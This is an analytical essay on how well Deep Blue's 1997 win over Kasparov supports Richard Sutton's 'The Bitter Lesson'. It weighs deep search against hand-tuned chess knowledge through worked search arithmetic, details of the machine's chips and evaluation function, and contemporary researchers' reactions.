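# Deep Blue in Richard Sutton's "The Bitter Lesson": how far search, and how far hand-tuned chess knowledge, beat Kasparov

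## What Sutton wrote, and how Deep Blue chose a move

"The Bitter Lesson" is a short essay on the history of artificial intelligence that the computer scientist Richard Sutton published on his website on 13 March 2019. He argues that, over the decades, general methods that can use growing amounts of computing power have beaten methods into which researchers built their own knowledge of a problem. His first example is computer chess. In May 1997 Deep Blue, a machine built by IBM, won a six-game match against Garry Kasparov, the world champion. The example fits Sutton's argument less neatly than it first appears, because Deep Blue combined an enormous search through possible moves with a scoring formula full of chess knowledge, most of which people had written and adjusted by hand.

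Sutton is a pioneer of reinforcement learning, the branch of AI in which programs learn by trial and error from rewards. He teaches at the University of Alberta and won the 2024 Turing Award, computing's highest honour, according to MIT's student newspaper, The Tech (2026). In July 2026 he still held the view he set out in 2019, telling a conference audience in Shanghai that coding human knowledge into AI holds the field back in the long run and that researchers should let the agent make its own discoveries (胡, 2026, *图灵奖得主理查德·萨顿：AI要像婴儿般自主进化*).

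### The thesis

Sutton (2019) starts his argument in *The Bitter Lesson* with the cost of a unit of computation, which has fallen exponentially for as long as AI has existed. Yet most researchers work as if the computing power available to them were fixed, which would make adding their own knowledge of the problem one of the few ways left to improve a program. Over a period slightly longer than a typical research project, far more computation becomes available, which favours methods that can use it.

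From this he draws four historical observations. AI researchers have often tried to build knowledge into their programs. Doing so always helps in the short term, and it pleases the researcher. In the long run the gains level off, and the built-in knowledge can even obstruct further progress. The breakthrough eventually comes from the opposite approach, scaling up computation through search and learning. Search here means working through possible moves and replies to see where they lead, and learning means that a program adjusts itself from data or experience. Sutton thinks both methods can keep improving more or less without limit as computation grows.

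Sutton concedes that knowledge and computation "need not run counter to each other", which matters for chess because Deep Blue's builders worked on both at once. He writes that the two tend to conflict in practice, because time spent on one is not spent on the other, researchers become attached to their approach, and hand-built knowledge complicates a program in ways that make it harder to scale.

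Rogers (2026), in *The human knowledge loophole in the 'bitter lesson' for LLMs*, separates a "hard" reading of Sutton's thesis, that scale is all anyone needs, from a "soft" reading, that approaches that rely on human knowledge have historically lost to approaches that rely on computation. Deep Blue can hardly support the hard reading, because it contained thousands of hand-written chess patterns, so only the soft reading is a serious candidate here.

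### The chess passage, claim by claim

Sutton discusses chess in five sentences. He does not name Deep Blue or IBM, though the description fits no other machine, and he cites no researcher. He writes that the methods that beat Kasparov "were based on massive, deep search". By his account, this dismayed most computer-chess researchers, who had pursued methods that drew on human understanding of the game, and they were "not good losers". They said that "brute force" might have won this time but was "not a general strategy", and was not how people play chess anyway. "Brute force" loosely means examining every legal move to some depth instead of only the promising ones. Sutton is paraphrasing people he does not identify, so "not a general strategy" cannot be treated as a record of what anyone said in 1997.

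In the essay's next paragraph, which is about the board game Go, Sutton says that learning by self-play, in which a program trains on games against itself, was important in Go and eventually in chess. He adds in brackets that "learning did not play a big role in the 1997 program". The match can therefore be evidence only for search, and not for learning, the other of his two scalable methods.

Five claims come out of all this that someone could check:

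- (A) Massive, deep search won the match.
- (B) The winning approach was simpler than the knowledge-based approaches and "vastly more effective".
- (C) Most computer-chess researchers had pursued methods built on human knowledge, and the result dismayed them.
- (D) Those researchers dismissed brute force as "not a general strategy".
- (E) Built-in knowledge helps at first, then reaches a plateau and gives way to search and learning.

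Claims A and B are about the machine, and the best evidence on them is the papers its builders published. B is harder to assess because Sutton doesn't say how to measure "simpler" and names no knowledge-based program for comparison. C and D are about people, and only what those people wrote or said at the time can settle them. E comes from the general part of the essay and rests partly on chess. It describes a pattern over decades, so a single match cannot establish it.

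Sutton had already written about Deep Blue by name in *Verification, The Key to AI* (2001). He recalled there that many early chess programmers had tried to tell the program what kind of move to make in each kind of position. The rules piled up, interacted in unexpected ways and needed constant repair, and the approach soon lost to the "brute force" searchers. He also remarked that even Deep Blue relied on a "human-tuned position-scoring function", which it could not assess for itself. So in 2001 he distinguished between knowledge used to choose moves, which had failed, and knowledge used to score positions, which Deep Blue still needed. The 2019 passage omits this distinction and contrasts search with human understanding of chess.

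### Minimax, alpha-beta and the evaluation function

The basic design of a chess program goes back to a 1949 proposal by the mathematician Claude Shannon. Hsu (1999), who designed Deep Blue's chess chips, explains how it works. If a computer could follow every line of play to the end of the game, it would need to recognise only wins, draws and losses. Chess has far too many lines of play for that, so the program stops after a certain number of plies (a ply is one move by one player). It then applies an evaluation function, a formula that estimates how good the position is for the computer, usually in units of a pawn. The program works backwards from these estimates by a rule called minimax, which takes the highest value when the computer is to move and assumes that the opponent will pick the lowest.

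For example, suppose the computer is searching a tree two plies deep, where it has three possible moves, the opponent has three replies to each, and the evaluation function has scored the nine resulting positions.

| Computer's move | Scores after the three replies | Value of the move |
|---|---|---|
| Rook move | +1, +2, +3 | +1 |
| Queen move | −9, +2, +4 | −9 |
| Pawn move | 0, +1, +5 | 0 |

Minimax chooses the rook move. The pawn move could lead to +5 and the queen move to +4, but only if the opponent blunders, and the opponent can answer the queen move by capturing the queen.

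Alpha-beta pruning reaches the same answer with less work. The program first finds that the rook move is worth +1. It then scores the first reply to the queen move at −9 and skips the other two, because the opponent can already hold the computer to −9 or worse. The first reply to the pawn move scores 0, which is also below +1, so the program skips the other two replies there as well. It has scored five of the nine positions, and the four it skipped could not have changed its choice.

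The saving depends heavily on the order in which the program searches the moves. If it had started with the queen move, then searched the pawn move and finally the rook move, it would never have had a good enough score to stop early, and it would have scored all nine. A program therefore needs a quick way to guess the best move before searching it. The Deep Blue chips used simple chess knowledge here too, trying captures first, beginning with low-valued pieces taking high-valued ones, and then the other moves according to how central they were.

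For a tree with W moves in every position and an even depth of D plies, pruning can at best reduce the number of final positions examined to 2 × W^(D/2) − 1. In *A Review of Game-Tree Pruning*, Marsland (1986) credits this result to Donald Knuth and Ronald Moore. With three moves and two plies, the minimum is 2 × 3 − 1 = 5, as in the table.

### Twelve plies in numbers

A chess position has about 35 legal moves on average, according to Marsland, so a 12-ply search without pruning would have to score 35¹² final positions, or about 3.4 × 10¹⁸. *Deep Blue* (2001), by Campbell, Hoane and Hsu, three of the machine's builders, reports that the machine examined an average of 126 million positions a second in searches longer than a minute during the 1997 match. At that speed, an unpruned search would have taken about 850 years for one move. Alpha-beta pruning with perfect move ordering would reduce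 the count to 2 × 35⁶ − 1, or about 3.7 × 10⁹, and the time to roughly 30 seconds.

These figures are idealised, with errors in both directions. No program orders its moves perfectly, though good ones come close: *Nearly Optimal Minimax Tree Search?* (Plaat, Schaeffer and colleagues, 1994) lists published results for four chess programs whose searches were between 1.2 and 2.2 times the minimum size. The formula also treats every line of play as separate, although in chess the same moves in a different order often lead to the same position. A program that stores earlier results in a table can reuse them, and Plaat and colleagues found that this shrank the minimal chess tree by a factor of four at nine plies. Deep Blue got only part of that benefit because its general-purpose processors kept such a table but its chess chips did not.

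In a three-minute search at its average speed, Deep Blue would have examined about 23 billion positions, six times the ideal figure for 12 plies. Some of the excess came from imperfect move ordering, and some from quiescence search, which examines captures and other forcing moves at the end of each line so that the program doesn't score a position halfway through an exchange of pieces. Hsu says programs with this feature usually spend at least half their computing time on it. Deep Blue also searched some lines much deeper than 12 plies.

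Without pruning, searching those 23 billion positions would have reached a depth of between six and seven plies. Alpha-beta roughly doubled that depth, and for a given depth it helped more than any hardware IBM could have bought. This fits Sutton's general picture rather well, because the algorithm contains nothing about chess. Plaat and colleagues tested it on checkers and Othello with similar success. But even with ideal pruning, each further ply multiplies the work by about six (the square root of 35), so doubling the machine's speed adds less than half a ply.

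### The machine and the two matches

Deep Blue ran on an IBM RS/6000 SP, a supercomputer with 30 processors, each of which controlled 16 custom-made chess chips, for a total of 480. Each chip could search 2 to 2.5 million positions a second. At full speed, the chips together would have searched about a billion positions a second, but the processors could not keep them all usefully busy, and the average in the match was an eighth of that. Hsu gives a speed of 200 million positions a second. Campbell and colleagues report that this speed was typical of quiet positions and that the machine averaged about 100 million in sharp tactical ones.

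Deep Blue divided its search among three layers. In a 12-ply search, one processor handled the first four plies, all 30 processors searched the next four, and the chess chips searched the last four and added a quiescence search. By Hsu's account, the number of positions grew about a thousandfold with each group of four plies. With about 35 legal moves per position, near-perfect pruning should give a factor close to that (35², or 1,225), while no pruning would give about 1.5 million (35⁴). The software on the processors handled less than one per cent of the positions but controlled two thirds of the search depth, so the designers could make it elaborate.

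The chips are an awkward example for an essay that argues for general methods. Each had an eight-by-eight array of cells, one for each square of the board, that worked out the moves, and a hardware evaluation function that recognised about 8,000 patterns. Hsu estimated that an ordinary computer would need up to 40,000 instructions to do what a chip did for a single position. Sutton acknowledges the "special hardware and software", but a large part of Deep Blue's computing power came from circuits that could only play chess, and falling prices alone would not have provided that power by 1997.

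Part of Claim A is that the search was deep. Campbell and colleagues fitted a line to timings from the match and estimated that a three-minute search reached an average depth of 12.2 plies, covering all moves except those that pruning could safely skip. Deep Blue searched forcing lines much deeper, to about 40 plies.

The builders wanted Deep Blue to search some lines more deeply than others. A program that searches every line to the same depth is prone to what programmers call the horizon effect. In Marsland's example, Black is bound to lose the queen but can delay the loss by sacrificing pawns one after another. An eight-ply search may then conclude that Black loses four pawns but keeps the queen, because the queen's capture lies just past the point where the search ends. Campbell and colleagues had also watched Deep Thought, a forerunner of Deep Blue, lose a correspondence match to Mike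 Valvo, who had clearly calculated further ahead than the machine. They concluded that strong human players see further than a uniform search could reach at any imaginable speed.

Their remedy was the search extension, which adds depth to lines in which one side keeps forcing the other's replies. Deep Blue gave a side credit, measured in quarters of a ply, for a move that was much better than all the alternatives. The only legal move in a position could earn a large credit, often enough for two full plies of extra depth. Once a side's credit on a line passed two plies, the program converted the surplus into depth. A credit of 2.5 added one ply, and 3.25 added two. The extensions reduced the uniform depth of the rest of the search by about two plies.

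The figure of 40 plies is less certain than the figure of 12. The team could not measure the full depth directly, so they estimated it by combining software measurements from a smaller version of the machine with simulations of the chips. For two positions from the 1997 match, they estimated the deepest lines at 29 to 39 plies and 30 to 40 plies. Even at the lower end, "massive, deep search" is a fair description. "Brute force" is less accurate because it describes the 12-ply search but not the methods used to select lines for deeper search.

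Kasparov beat Deep Blue 4–2 in Philadelphia in February 1996, after the first four games had left them level. That version had 216 chips and searched 50 to 100 million positions a second. For the rematch in New York in May 1997, the team more than doubled the number of chips, and Deep Blue won 3.5–2.5, with a draw counting half a point. Hsu calculated that this score corresponded to an Elo rating of about 2875, against Kasparov's 2815. A 200-point lead predicts a score of about 76 per cent, so a 60-point lead is modest, and Hsu warned against taking a figure from six games too seriously. The team had also redesigned the evaluation function between the matches, so the two scores don't show whether the extra speed or the extra chess knowledge turned a defeat into a win.

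## Did search or chess knowledge win the match?

The two match scores would be weak evidence on this question even if the team had changed only one thing between matches. Deep Blue won one game, drew two and lost three in Philadelphia, then won two, drew three and lost one in New York, raising its score from 2 points to 3.5. The results of those twelve games varied so widely that two six-game matches between unchanged opponents would often differ by a point or more. Deep Blue's predecessors and smaller versions of the machine give a better idea of how much speed and chess knowledge each added.

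### The case for search

Deep Blue was the last in a line of machines that Hsu and his fellow graduate students began at Carnegie Mellon University. Campbell and colleagues give each machine's speed and the number of groups its chess features fell into.

| Machine | First played | Chess processors | Positions a second | Feature groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChipTest | 1986 | 1 | 50,000 | 1 |
| ChipTest-m | 1987 | 1 | 400,000 | 1 |
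| Deep Thought | 1988 | 2–6 | 700,000–2 million | 4 |
| Deep Thought 2 | 1991 | 14–24 | 4–7 million | 4 |
| Deep Blue (first version) | 1996 | 216 | 50–100 million | 32 |
| Deep Blue (second version) | 1997 | 480 | 100–200 million | 38 |

Search speed rose 2,000- to 4,000-fold in eleven years. But the number of feature groups grew too, mostly between Deep Thought 2 and the first Deep Blue, when speed also rose about tenfold. Only the early rows come close to isolating the effect of search. Hsu, Anantharaman and colleagues (1990) report in *A Grandmaster Chess Machine* that ChipTest, not yet fully debugged, managed only an even score at the 1986 North American computer championship. A year later it still had only one feature group, but it was eight times faster, had a new search extension for lines with a single good reply, and won the championship in a clean sweep.

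Deep Thought's results are better evidence for Sutton than the Kasparov match. In 1988 it beat Bent Larsen, a former contender for the world title, and it then scored 50 per cent in ten tournament games against grandmasters. Its builders admitted that its evaluation function was probably worse than those of the top commercial chess machines, on which programmers had spent years. "Deep Thought sees far but notices little", they wrote. *Computer Chess and Search* draws a similar lesson from Belle, a Bell Laboratories chess machine that won a play-off for the world computer title. It describes the victory as perhaps the best evidence up to then that deeper search more than makes up for an apparent lack of knowledge.

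Programmers noticed in the 1970s that each extra ply of search added about 200 rating points. Hsu charted rating against search depth in his slides for a talk after the 1997 match, *Designing a Single Chip Chess Grandmaster While Knowing Nothing About Chess*. The chart shows Belle at depths from four to eight and a "target zone" for Deep Blue. Hsu concluded that search speed "appears to be a necessary condition" for beating the champion.

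In 1990 he and his colleagues had been bolder. They were planning a machine to search a billion positions a second, and they expected it to seriously challenge the champion on speed alone. Other improvements would then let it win, perhaps as early as 1992. They projected a rating of 3400, about 800 points above Deep Thought. Each extra ply takes about six times the work, so a thousandfold gain in speed adds nearly four plies, each adding 200 points. Kasparov told them that such a machine might beat most grandmasters, "But not Karpov and me!", because the very best players could prepare to exploit a computer's special weaknesses.

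Deep Blue averaged 126 million positions a second, about 170 times Deep Thought's speed. By the same arithmetic, that speedup is worth 2.9 plies, or some 570 points. Deep Thought had performed at just over 2600, so Deep Blue should have reached nearly 3200. Hsu put its performance against Kasparov at about 2875, although it also had a much richer evaluation function. The shortfall of about 300 points is very rough, because the two ratings come from different lists and the later one rests on six games, but it suggests that extra speed helped less against Kasparov than the rule predicts.

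### The case for chess knowledge

By 1997 the builders no longer thought speed would be enough. Hsu blamed the 1996 defeat on gaps in the machine's chess knowledge, which Kasparov found during the first four games and exploited in the last two. The International Master David Levy had done the same in 1984 to Cray Blitz, a program that ran on a Cray supercomputer. The program was about as strong as he was, but he played to its weaknesses and won 4–0. Hsu responded by putting as much adjustable chess knowledge on each chip as would fit, and he ranked speed second. The team could then change the weights given to that knowledge in software, and did so between games in New York.

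After the 1996 match, Campbell and colleagues judged the machine's search acceptable and spent the "vast majority" of their time on a new evaluation function. The number of features rose from about 6,400 to over 8,000. Some of the new features dealt with particular problems the team had seen in the Kasparov games or in test games against grandmaster Joel Benjamin.

The Deep Blue team chose to work on chess knowledge and largely left alone the code that divided the search among the processors, although that code wasted most of the hardware's capacity. In tests with 24 chips, the search ran about 18 times as fast as on one chip in quiet positions, but only 7 times as fast in tactical ones. The team estimated that the full machine was 12 per cent efficient in quiet positions and 8 per cent efficient in tactical ones, so its 480 chips did the work of roughly 40 to 60 perfectly coordinated ones.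 Hsu thought more programming could have made the system two to four times faster, which would have been worth about 80 to 150 rating points by the old rule relating search speed to rating.

The team's year of work, spent mostly on evaluation, is strong evidence about where they expected the next gain to come from, but weaker evidence about what made the machine strong overall. They could raise speed by adding chips and newer IBM processors, while better chess knowledge took months of their own work, so search could still have supplied most of the playing strength.

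People also supplied knowledge about openings. Benjamin and three other grandmasters compiled an opening book of about 4,000 positions by hand, and Deep Blue checked every position overnight. The lines they had prepared especially for Kasparov never came up in the match. Where the book ran out, Deep Blue used an "extended book" based on 700,000 grandmaster games. It gave each move a bonus or penalty according to how often grandmasters had played it, how strong those players were, how recently they had played it and how well it had done. Deep Blue would choose a move with a bonus unless its search found another move that was better by more than the bonus, which could be as much as half a pawn. Sometimes it played the favoured move without searching.

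TechTalks' *The real "Bitter Lesson" of artificial intelligence* (2022) cites Deep Blue's opening moves and evaluation function to rebut the claim that the machine had no human knowledge built in. That claim is false, but Sutton did not make it. He called the winning approach "simpler" (Claim B), which is hard to defend for the machine as a whole. Hsu thought its evaluation function was probably "more complicated than anything ever described in the computer chess literature". "Simpler" fits better if Sutton was comparing the approach with the early programs he had criticised in 2001, which used rules to pick moves rather than to score positions.

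### What the evaluation function contained

In outline the evaluation function was a weighted sum:

V = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + w_Kx_K

Each x represents whether, or how strongly, a feature is present on the board, and each w is that feature's weight. The builders could set 8,150 parameters. About 8,000 of these were for real features, and the rest either described impossible situations, such as a pawn on its own first rank, or served for control. Deep Blue also rescaled some weights during the search, so the actual calculation was slightly more complicated than the formula. For example, an exposed king mattered less once most of the pieces were gone.

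The figure of 8,000 overstates how many separate judgements people made. A table with 1,024 entries gave a value to each type of piece on each square. The builders also wrote a program that set groups of related weights together, because choosing thousands of them one at a time was impractical.

The table for rooks on files shows what the more elaborate features were like. A file is a column of the board, and a rook is strongest on a file that no pawn blocks. For each file, and for each side, the chip worked out five things:

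- whether an enemy pawn stood on the file (two possibilities);
- how well the enemy guarded that pawn or, if there was none, the far end of the file (four);
- whether the side had a pawn of its own there (two);
- how many of its rooks were not stuck behind its own pawns (none, one or two);
- how close the file was to the centre (four).

Multiplying these gives 192 combinations, each with its own table entry containing a base value and two king-safety multipliers. The base value went directly into the score. If the file ran next to the enemy king, the chip also multiplied the base value by 0.5, 1, 1.5 or 2 and used the result in its king-safety calculation. One multiplier applied when the kings had castled on the same side, and the other when they had castled on opposite sides, where attacks on the king tend to be more dangerous.

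Suppose a rook on an open file has a base value of 20, the file is next to the enemy king, and the multiplier is 1.5. The chip adds 20 directly to the score and another 30 (20 × 1.5) to the king-safety calculation. In an endgame, it would scale the king-safety part down almost to nothing but keep the 20.

The builders added an exception for levers, which are pawns that can capture an enemy pawn. A lever blocks the rook for now, but the file may open as soon as the pawns are exchanged, so Deep Blue gave the rook about half the value of an open file. Campbell and colleagues write that this rule was "of critical importance" in game 2, Deep Blue's first win in New York.

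The rule shows how chess knowledge can help a program that already searches deeply. If the pawns are exchanged within the next few moves, search alone will find the open file. But if a player can delay the exchange for ten moves, even a 12-ply search may never reach it, and the program relies on the half-value to count the rook as well placed. Strong players know this from experience, and here they gave it to the program as a number.

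Most of the positions Deep Blue examined did not need this kind of knowledge. The chip first made a quick estimate, based mainly on which pieces were on the board and where they stood, and evaluated the detailed features only if that estimate was inconclusive. Most positions in a deep search are badly lopsided, because the program has to look at terrible moves as well as good ones. Hsu says that only about 15 per cent required the detailed evaluation. But these were the close positions, which usually decide games between grandmasters.

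Putting the evaluation on a chip also removed the trade-off between chess knowledge and search depth. In an ordinary program, every new feature takes time to compute, so extra knowledge means a shallower search. This had been a problem for Deep Thought 2, whose hardware could not detect bishops of opposite colours, a well-known sign that an endgame may be drawn. The software patch that corrected the omission slowed the whole machine. On the Deep Blue chip, the evaluation took the same time whatever the weights were, but the builders could not add a feature once the chip had been made.

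### A slow chip and two small machines

The closest thing to a controlled test happened by accident. Early in 1997, Hsu's team had a single new chip running at 70 per cent of its clock speed, and a hardware bug cut its efficiency to 10 to 20 per cent. Together these reduced it to 7 to 14 per cent of its normal speed, about as fast as the fastest commercial chess program on a personal computer of the time. It won all ten games the team played against two of the top commercial programs.

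Hsu concluded, with about 95 per cent confidence, that the chip was at least 200 rating points stronger than its opponents. A 200-point lead predicts a 76 per cent score, and at that rate the chance of winning ten games in a row is 0.76¹⁰, or about 6 per cent, which is consistent with his estimate. His team scored 95 per cent over 40 games, including 30 more with either a single chip or a 24-chip machine called Deep Blue Jr.

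Since the speeds were similar in the first ten games, something else must have produced the lead, and the evaluation function is the obvious candidate. Hsu noticed that his systems repeatedly exploited serious positional weaknesses in the commercial programs. He therefore warned that the results were weak evidence of real playing strength.

But the chip differed from its opponents in its search as well as its chess knowledge. Its quiescence search could follow checks and escapes from check, where many programs looked only at captures. Two programs may therefore examine the same number of positions but follow very different lines. There were also only ten games, played during a debugging session and reported only by the chip's designer. The test rules out raw speed as the explanation for those ten wins, but it doesn't show how much came from better evaluation and how much from better-directed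 search.

Two versions of Deep Blue Jr. can also be compared, though the builders did not make this comparison themselves. Before the 1996 match, a version with 24 of the old chips scored 2.5 out of 6 against three grandmasters, including a 2–0 loss to Benjamin. Before the 1997 match, a version with 24 of the new chips scored 3 out of 4 against two other grandmasters. The 1997 version also beat the grandmasters working on the project by better than three to one. Each new chip was only about a quarter faster than an old one, which was worth perhaps 25 rating points. Most of the improvement therefore probably came from the redesigned evaluation. However, the opponents were different, and the new chips also searched somewhat better.

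Comparing Deep Blue Jr. with the full 1997 machine instead isolates the effect of speed, because both used the same chips and evaluation function but the full machine was about five times as fast. Hsu rated Deep Blue Jr. at 2700 or more and the full machine at about 2875. That gap is close to what the rule of 200 points per ply predicts, though with so few games the agreement may be luck. Together, the two comparisons suggest that around 1997 more speed and more chess knowledge each still made the machine noticeably stronger.

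### How far learning set the weights

Accounts of Deep Blue disagree about where its weights came from. Plaat (2020) writes in *Learning to Play*, his textbook on reinforcement learning in games, that they were "initially tuned by supervised learning, and not by hand", meaning that a program adjusted them to match strong players' moves in a database of master games. He thinks one could equally well credit the victory to machine learning. *Artificial Intelligence as Structural Estimation* (2017) reports instead that grandmasters advised the team, which used no statistical analysis and no data from professional games.

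The builders' paper supports neither answer. Campbell and colleagues say that people created or tuned the large majority of the features and weights by hand, with help from automated tools in two cases. One tool adjusted selected weights step by step and looked for features whose weights never settled, which suggested that those features needed more context. A person then examined them. After such checks, the team revised the features for king safety, piece mobility and rooks on files.

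The other tool, Gerald Tesauro's comparison training, did learn weights. *Comparison Training for Computer Chinese Chess* (2018) classes the method as supervised learning. The program scores the position after an expert's move and the positions after the other legal moves. Whenever an alternative scores higher, the program adjusts the weights to favour the expert's move. Comparison training on the weights for pawn shelter, the pawns that protect a king, showed that the hand-tuned values were consistently too low. The team raised them before the 1997 match, and Campbell and colleagues cite "some evidence" that this improved the machine's play. The pawn-shelter tables held 768 of the 8,096 table entries, a little under a tenth.

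Plaat's description fits Deep Thought much better. In 1988 Andreas Nowatzyk, a member of that team, wrote a program to tune Deep Thought's hundred or so parameters on 868 grandmaster games. Nowatzyk (2000) explains in *DT eval tune* that he would ideally have fitted the evaluation function to the true value of each position by least squares, the standard way to find the weights with the smallest total squared error. Because nobody knew the true values, he assumed that the winner's move in each position led to a better position than the moves the winner had rejected. He adjusted the target scores slightly to reflect this, solved for new weights and repeated the process.

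The tuning worked only up to a point. Nowatzyk found that agreeing more often with grandmasters did not always mean playing better. The best weights usually appeared after 10 to 15 rounds, while agreement kept rising until round 20 or 30. He also thought that 868 games were too few for that many parameters. He last used the program in the summer of 1988, long before the team designed the Deep Blue chips. Some of Deep Thought's values may have survived as starting points, which would make Plaat's "initially" partly right, but Campbell and colleagues do not mention this.

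Sutton was right that learning played little part in 1997. But before beating Kasparov, the team had moved from a program that learned most of its weights to one whose weights people mostly set by hand, which is awkward for his argument. A defender of Sutton could answer that 1980s computers were too weak, and a few hundred games too few, for learning to show its value. Nowatzyk complained about both, which gives this answer some support.

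### Nielsen's hybrid and Sutton's reply

In rough notes on Sutton's essay, Michael Nielsen, a writer on science and computing, accepts that Deep Blue was a triumph of massive, deep search but says it was also a triumph of expert chess knowledge, citing the lever rule. He thinks this hybrid was the right thing to build in 1997. He guesses, admitting he has no evidence, that Deep Blue would have easily beaten a program that tried to learn chess from scratch on the computers of that time. He also objects that Sutton's thesis is about what works "ultimately", which gives little guidance to someone choosing a method for the next five or ten years.

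Campbell and colleagues, who built Deep Blue, hold a view close to Nielsen's. They write that no single factor explains the win and call the search capacity, the uneven search and the complex evaluation function "all critical".

Sutton could accept all of this and still reply that search mattered more than knowledge. Deep Thought reached grandmaster level with deep search and modest knowledge, and none of the machines described here reached it with rich knowledge and shallow search. Placing a rook well is worth a fraction of a pawn, while overlooking a tactic can lose the rook itself. Fine positional judgement therefore decides games only once the search has dealt with the tactics, so knowledge like the lever rule may have helped only because Deep Blue searched so deeply.

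The slowed chip doesn't refute this reply, since even at a tenth of its speed it searched a few hundred thousand positions a second, more than the champion programs of the mid-1980s. But if the reply is right, deep search was only necessary for the win, which is a weaker conclusion than Claim A. To show that search won the match, someone would have had to run the 480 chips against Kasparov with Deep Thought's evaluation function. The only machine that played him with anything like that function was a six-processor Deep Thought in 1989, which lost easily but ran at about a sixtieth of the 480 chips' speed.

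## What researchers said about "brute force" in 1997

Claim C, that most computer-chess researchers were dismayed, is hard to reconcile with the timeline, because by 1997 the people who built strong chess programs had relied on deep search rather than human knowledge for about twenty years.

### How search took over

The two camps go back to Claude Shannon. According to Ensmenger's history of chess in AI research, *Is chess the drosophila of artificial intelligence?* (2011), Shannon proposed two kinds of program: Type A, which used brute force, and Type B, which would concentrate on promising moves, as a strong player does. Shannon preferred Type B and expected Type A to be "both slow and a weak player", but Type A was the one he described in detail, and it was easy to program.

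Many early researchers shared his preference. *Cracking Go* (Hsu, 2007) recalls that they often came from psychology or AI and believed that chess programs should mimic human thinking. Allen Newell, Clifford Shaw and Herbert Simon, who wrote a chess program in 1958, thought it essential that a program find good moves for the right reasons. In practice, selective programs sometimes threw out the best move without examining it. *Silicon Champions of the Game* (Peterson, 1997) reports that programmers found it extremely difficult to give a program enough knowledge to avoid major mistakes.

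Ensmenger dates the change to the early 1970s, when Chess 4.0, a Type A program, won the American computer championship. After that, he writes, Type B approaches were "almost completely abandoned". Hsu dates it a little later, crediting Chess 4.5, a successor from the late 1970s, with first showing that faster hardware might achieve more than imitating human thought. He calls all modern chess programs its "clones" in one way or another.

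Some researchers were still looking for alternatives to brute force in 1997. DeCoste lists several in *The Future of Chess-Playing Technologies* (1997). Hans Berliner's B* algorithm gives each move a high and a low estimate, and searches until one move's low estimate is higher than every other move's high estimate. Eric Baum used probabilities to decide which positions were most worth exploring next. NeuroChess learned its evaluation function. These were mostly new forms of search and learning, the two methods Sutton recommends, and few were attempts to copy how masters think.

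We can also read Sutton's sentence more narrowly, as a claim about most of the researchers who had pursued methods based on human knowledge, however few they were. That claim is easier to defend, but we would learn much less about the field from the dismay of a small group.

Some researchers were unhappy with brute force years before the match. In a 1989 paper quoted by Ensmenger, Jonathan Schaeffer and Mikhail Donskoy, who both worked on chess programs, called it "unfortunate that computer chess was given such a powerful idea so early". Two years later, Schaeffer planned to use a panel at a large AI conference to discuss topics that the field had neglected because it treated chess as competitive engineering instead of science, according to the programme, *IJCAI 1991 Panel* (1991). Hsu, who was on the same panel, planned to argue that machines should take more responsibility for their own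 chess knowledge, but his team later tuned much of Deep Blue's knowledge by hand.

### The chess programmers

Schaeffer had criticised brute force in 1989, so his reaction to the match is a good test of Claim C. He had also built Chinook, the leading checkers program. In their match report, *Kasparov versus Deep Blue* (1997), Schaeffer and Plaat wrote that the Deep Blue team had won the "holy grail of computer chess" and deserved congratulations from the entire computer-chess community. They said most of that community had not expected the victory so soon.

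They did have reservations. They thought Kasparov had played the better chess and wasted his chances, and that IBM had bought its match with the champion when a human challenger would have had to qualify. They also considered beating him minor compared with the real-world problems AI researchers were working on. But they did not complain about search. Twice they remarked that Deep Blue had missed a draw, or allowed one, that it would have seen with "a few more ply" of search. They credited the grandmasters' tuning too, and thought the biggest improvement was in the evaluation function.

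Kasparov is the only person in Schaeffer and Plaat's report who took the loss badly. He suggested that a person might have chosen some of Deep Blue's moves in game 2. One bishop move particularly troubled him, because he thought only the world's top players could find it. Schaeffer and Plaat attributed the move to a longer search. Deep Blue spent about 15 minutes on it, five times its usual allowance. Its first choice, a queen move, won material but gave Kasparov good play in return. By searching longer, it found that the bishop move kept the gain without giving him that play.

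Berliner, who had invented a selective search algorithm himself, told Peterson that "the message from chess is profound and widely applicable" and that brute force was "a practical way of doing things". This is close to the opposite of the dismay Sutton reports, though Berliner had better reason than most to feel it. He also said that Deep Blue had played as if it had goals, and that some mechanism other than search depth was almost certainly responsible.

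Monty Newborn, who had written chess programs since the 1960s, told Peterson that the whole field of AI had a lot to learn from computer chess. He added that faster machines had helped, contrary to what many people had argued "a number of years ago". His remark supports Sutton's memory of a dispute over brute force, but dates the dispute to well before 1997.

Robert Levinson, at the University of California, Santa Cruz, comes closer to Sutton's description. His chess program, Morph, learned patterns on its own. Shortly before the rematch, the university publication UCSC Currents reported his view that Deep Blue was a wonderful piece of engineering but "a long way from artificial intelligence", even if its approach proved the best way to beat the champion. He and his student Jeff Wilkinson made their case in a paper, "Deep Blue is still an infant". Levinson thought the machine lacked "autonomy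 and adaptability". Like Sutton, he wanted a machine that learned, but his criticism came before Kasparov's defeat and so was not a reaction to it.

DeCoste, an engineer at NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory who was developing Chester, a chess program meant to learn its evaluation function, also wrote before the rematch. He asked whether the success of brute force showed that chess was too simple to need AI methods that scale up to harder tasks. He also had "considerable doubts" that brute force would beat Kasparov, because recent work suggested that deeper search brought diminishing returns from about ten plies. Yet he defended the matches because researchers would have to justify more sophisticated methods against what brute force could do. After Deep Blue won despite his doubts, DeCoste (1998) still argued that the matches had had a "significant positive impact" on research in both computer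 chess and AI.

### The critics in AI

John McCarthy, one of the founders of AI, best fits Sutton's description. He had worked on a chess program in the 1960s, but by 1997 he was writing mainly as a critic of what computer chess had become. Less than a month after the match, he complained in *Science* that the field had developed as genetics might have if geneticists had spent the years since 1910 breeding racing fruit flies. There would be some science, he wrote, "but mainly we would have very fast fruit flies" (McCarthy 1997, *AI as Sport*).

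He named two techniques that programmers had dropped while "substituting computer power for thought". Early programs picked out promising moves and ignored the rest. One Soviet program also rejected moves similar to those it had already found to be bad in a similar position, unless something had changed to make them worth another look. Programs of the 1990s instead spent most of their time rejecting the same moves millions of times.

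A third human technique was partitioning, or analysing parts of a position separately and then considering how they interact. McCarthy asked readers to imagine chess on a board 8 squares by 32. People would play it almost as well as ordinary chess because they would divide the board into parts. Existing programs would face too many moves to search deeply. This is a serious argument that brute force is not general, and that it works in chess partly because the board is small.

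McCarthy conceded that examining every move had made programs stronger. He proposed tournaments with severe limits on computation, perhaps one second a move on identical machines, so that programmers would have to find better ideas. His article expresses the dismay, and in substance the objection, that Sutton's essay describes. McCarthy had been complaining since before Deep Blue's victory. He had already written in a draft that chess programming had taken on the characteristics "of a sport and of a business" (McCarthy, 1989). He wanted programs to have general reasoning techniques that would also work on harder problems, rather than more facts about chess.

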